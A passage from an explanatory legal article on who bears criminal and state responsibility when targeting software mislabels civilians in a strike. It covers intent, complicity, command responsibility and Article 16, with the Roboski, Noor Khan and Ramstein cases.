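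A prosecutor could argue that this knowledge meets even the ICC's standard. The defence would reply that the crime requires an attack directed against civilians, and that the commander aimed every strike at a supposed launcher. The prosecutor's argument is serious but has little precedent. No similar argument applies to the commander in the original example, who had only misleading test results.

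Even when no war crime has been committed, many countries can prosecute soldiers under their own laws for negligent killing or dereliction of duty, neither of which requires intent to harm civilians. For the lorry strike, such a charge would be much more realistic than a war crimes trial.

### Aiding and abetting

The officer's honest mistake also makes it difficult to convict the people who supplied the label as accomplices. An accomplice normally has to assist someone else's crime, and the officer may not have committed one.

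An exception arises if the drone supervisor recognised the lorry as civilian, wanted the farm workers dead and let the false label stand. The ICC statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. The supervisor could therefore be guilty as a perpetrator who acted through the deceived officer.

When the person who fires commits a crime, courts differ on what a helper must have known or intended to be liable. The ICC statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal required a substantial contribution and knowledge that it assisted the crime, but not a shared purpose. In 2013 its appeal judges acquitted the Yugoslav army chief Momčilo Perišić because his aid was not "specifically directed" at crimes. Less than a year later, appeal judges in another case rejected the requirement of specific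 direction.

These differences could decide the case of an analyst who sends an ally the locations of suspected militants, knowing that the ally deliberately bombs their families. The analyst's purpose may be only to defeat the militants. Under the tribunal's later approach, the analyst's knowledge could be enough for liability. At the ICC, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on a separate provision covering people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends.

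A developer is usually even less likely to be liable. Knowing that software makes mistakes is different from knowing that its user plans a crime, and most developers do not intend to help commit one. A developer who agreed to label farmers as fighters so that an army could kill them could not rely on this defence.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of a crime they neither ordered nor assisted. Under the ICC statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

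Command responsibility depends on a crime by subordinates, so a commander who "should have known" that software was being used carelessly is not liable on that basis alone. If the approving officer and the battery crew made an honest mistake, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. The software does not count as the offending subordinate, because it is not a person with criminal intent. Some lawyers have proposed treating autonomous weapons like subordinates, but a court would have to extend the rule considerably to do so.

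Command responsibility could matter if people used the system to hide deliberate crimes. For example, if an officer repeatedly opened clear video of farm vehicles and approved strikes on them anyway, a commander who received logs showing this and did nothing could be criminally responsible.

The table applies the international rules to the people in the lorry strike.

| Person | What is missing for a war crime | What could change the answer |
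|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Intent to attack civilians | Seeing the pipes and approving anyway |
| Drone supervisor | Knowledge that the lorry was civilian | Recognising the lorry and letting the false label stand |
| Commander | Intent, and any crime by subordinates | Learning that officers were approving strikes on known civilians |
| Battery commander | Knowledge of the mistake | Receiving a clear warning and firing anyway |
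| Developer | A crime to assist, and the necessary purpose or knowledge | Knowingly building software to select civilians |

### When a state is responsible

A state can be responsible even if no person in the table has committed a crime. The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, are the main statement of the rules. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

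*Attribution*, which means treating a person's conduct as the state's own, is the easier part of the lorry case. Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's, even if they exceed their orders. A contractor's conduct can count too if the law gives the contractor governmental powers or if the state directs or controls the work. A private developer's conduct in its own office usually doesn't count, but the army's decision to use the software does. The state therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the error.

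Proving a breach is harder. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable, honest mistake violates the ban on attacking civilians. But the army could have sent the officer a picture, so it probably did not do everything feasible to verify the target. This failure can be attributed to the state even if it resulted from several small omissions by different people. But Bo and colleagues warn that if many people share the work, it may be difficult to show when and where a breach occurred.

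A state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation, which can include compensation. These duties are hard to enforce because victims usually can't sue a state in the International Court of Justice, and national courts often refuse claims about military operations. After the Kunduz airstrike, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the country's ordinary law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad. In 2020 the Constitutional Court criticised that blanket exclusion but did not overturn the result.

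### Helping another state's strike

If one state's drone sends a target's location and another state's aircraft fires on it, Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility applies. A state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible for its assistance if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The state that fired is responsible for the strike. The International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

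Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires a state that helps another commit a wrongful act to know the circumstances, but the commission's commentary says the helper must also intend to facilitate the act. A state that shares a location for a lawful purpose would rarely meet the intent requirement, even if it expected some unlawful strikes. Some lawyers therefore rely on the article's text alone, or argue that a state that deliberately avoids learning the truth should count as knowing it.

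The table imagines that State A operates the drone and State B fires at the lorry.

| What the states know and do | Likely result under Article 16 |
|---|---|
| A sends an honest but wrong report, and B makes every feasible check | No responsibility for A if B's reasonable mistake was lawful |
| A hides its drone's high error rate, and B reasonably trusts the report | Article 16 may not apply, because B may have done nothing wrong |
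| A knows that B never checks reports, and keeps sending them | A strong case if knowledge is enough, and a weaker one if A must intend to help the violation |
| A and B both know that the lorry is civilian | A is responsible if its report contributed significantly |

The second row is the most troubling, because A may be the more culpable state. A court would have to ask whether A had breached an obligation of its own. If A's officers were helping to plan the attack, for example, A could have its own duty to verify the target.

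Disputes over one state's help with another state's strike seldom reach an international ruling. The International Court of Justice won't decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. If a victim's government sued the state that supplied the target location, the court could dismiss the case without ruling on that help, because it would first have to decide whether the strike was lawful, and the state that carried it out had not consented.

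### Roboski

Of the three cases here, the strike near the Turkish village of Roboski on 28 December 2011 is the closest to the lorry example. It followed a report from an unarmed American Predator. Turkish aircraft killed 34 civilian villagers, many of them teenagers, who were smuggling fuel and cigarettes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that Turkish officers had sent the Predator elsewhere after its report and before the attack. Turkey's General Staff disputed the account of the detection, saying a Turkish drone had spotted the group first.

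In January 2014, a Turkish military prosecutor decided not to charge anyone and called the strike an unavoidable mistake. The Constitutional Court rejected the families' complaint in 2016 because their lawyers had submitted documents late. In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights declared their application inadmissible because the missed deadline meant they had not properly used the remedies available in Turkey.

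No court therefore ruled on whether the strike was lawful, and American responsibility never came before these courts. An Article 16 claim would have to show that Turkey acted unlawfully and that the Americans knew the relevant circumstances. The American analysts had judged that the group might be Kurdish fighters, so the available evidence doesn't show that they knew the people were civilians. What they told Turkey about their doubts and what they knew about Turkey's checks would be important evidence.

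### Noor Khan

In March 2011, an American drone strike on a meeting of elders in Datta Khel, Pakistan, killed more than 40 people, including Noor Khan's father. The press reported that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was giving the United States *locational intelligence*, or information about where people were. Khan asked the English courts to declare that a British official who passed on such information could be committing a crime.

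Khan's main argument relied on the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers a person who assists a crime believing that someone will commit it, whether or not anyone does. He argued that the CIA's drone operators did not have the immunity that soldiers have, so the killings could be murder under English law, and British officials who foresaw them could be guilty of assisting murder. He also argued that officials might be assisting war crimes or crimes against humanity.

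In December 2012 the High Court refused to let the case proceed, and the Court of Appeal did the same in January 2014. The appeal judges accepted that Khan was formally asking only about British officials. But they thought a ruling in his favour would amount to condemning the United States, and English courts normally decline to judge a foreign state's acts abroad.

The government neither confirmed nor denied sharing the intelligence. The courts did not decide whether it had done so, whether the strikes were lawful, or whether an official who sent a location could be guilty, so the decision does not establish that sharing locations is legal. A later claimant might have a better chance of a hearing, because in 2017 the Supreme Court allowed a claim about British complicity in the abduction of the Libyan dissident Abdul-Hakim Belhaj to proceed despite similar objections.

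### Ramstein

The German case concerned data used to control armed drones, not data on a target's location. According to the claimants' account in Talmon's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), the drones used in Yemen typically took off from Djibouti while their pilots worked in the United States. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025) explains that the Earth's curvature prevents a single satellite from connecting the two regions. A relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, therefore passes on the signals.

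In August 2012, an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaida. Relatives of the cleric and the policeman sued Germany in 2014, asking the courts to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein air base for such strikes. They lost in Cologne but partly won on appeal in 2019. The appeal court held that Germany had to assure itself that the operations were lawful but did not have to ban them, according to extracts in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2020, finding Germany's diplomatic efforts sufficient, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the claimants.

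On 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint but held that Germany's constitution can require the government to protect foreigners abroad from another state's unlawful attacks. This duty arises only if the danger has a sufficient link to German public authority and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of the international rules that protect life.

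To establish the link, the court required a specific contribution of some weight. The United States had told the German defence ministry about the planned relay station in 2010 and 2011, and the ministry had raised no objection. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, conclude that the court found this link sufficient, whereas osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left Germany's constitutional responsibility open. According to the passage Alpmann Schmidt quotes, the circumstances only "appear" suitable to create a special German responsibility. The safest reading is that the link is probable but not settled, since the complaint failed on the other condition.

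The court found no serious risk of systematic violations. It considered the American criteria for deciding who could be attacked legally defensible, even though others interpret the law more narrowly, and it gave considerable weight to the German government's own legal view. Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling* reports that the court also held that a high number of civilian deaths could not by itself prove such a risk. Frau and Brunner praise the court's analysis of the law of war as careful, but two ECCHR lawyers argue in *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the court did not properly review its own conditions.

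The court did not decide whether American assurances would have been enough if Germany had owed the relatives a duty. The judgment also does not establish that the 2012 strike was lawful, because the test concerned systematic violations and not a single attack. The court applied German constitutional law, so it did not rule that Germany complied with Article 16.

The reasoning about Germany's link to the strikes is the most useful part for other states that host relay equipment. Germany had received notice of the purpose-built relay equipment and had the power to object. A state with only an internet cable crossing its territory would have a much weaker connection to a strike.

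In February 2026 the same court declined to hear a complaint from a Palestinian man in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. It relied on the principles from the Ramstein judgment but did not decide whether Germany owed him a specific duty of protection. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court held that he had no standing and that Germany's export rules already fulfilled its general duty.
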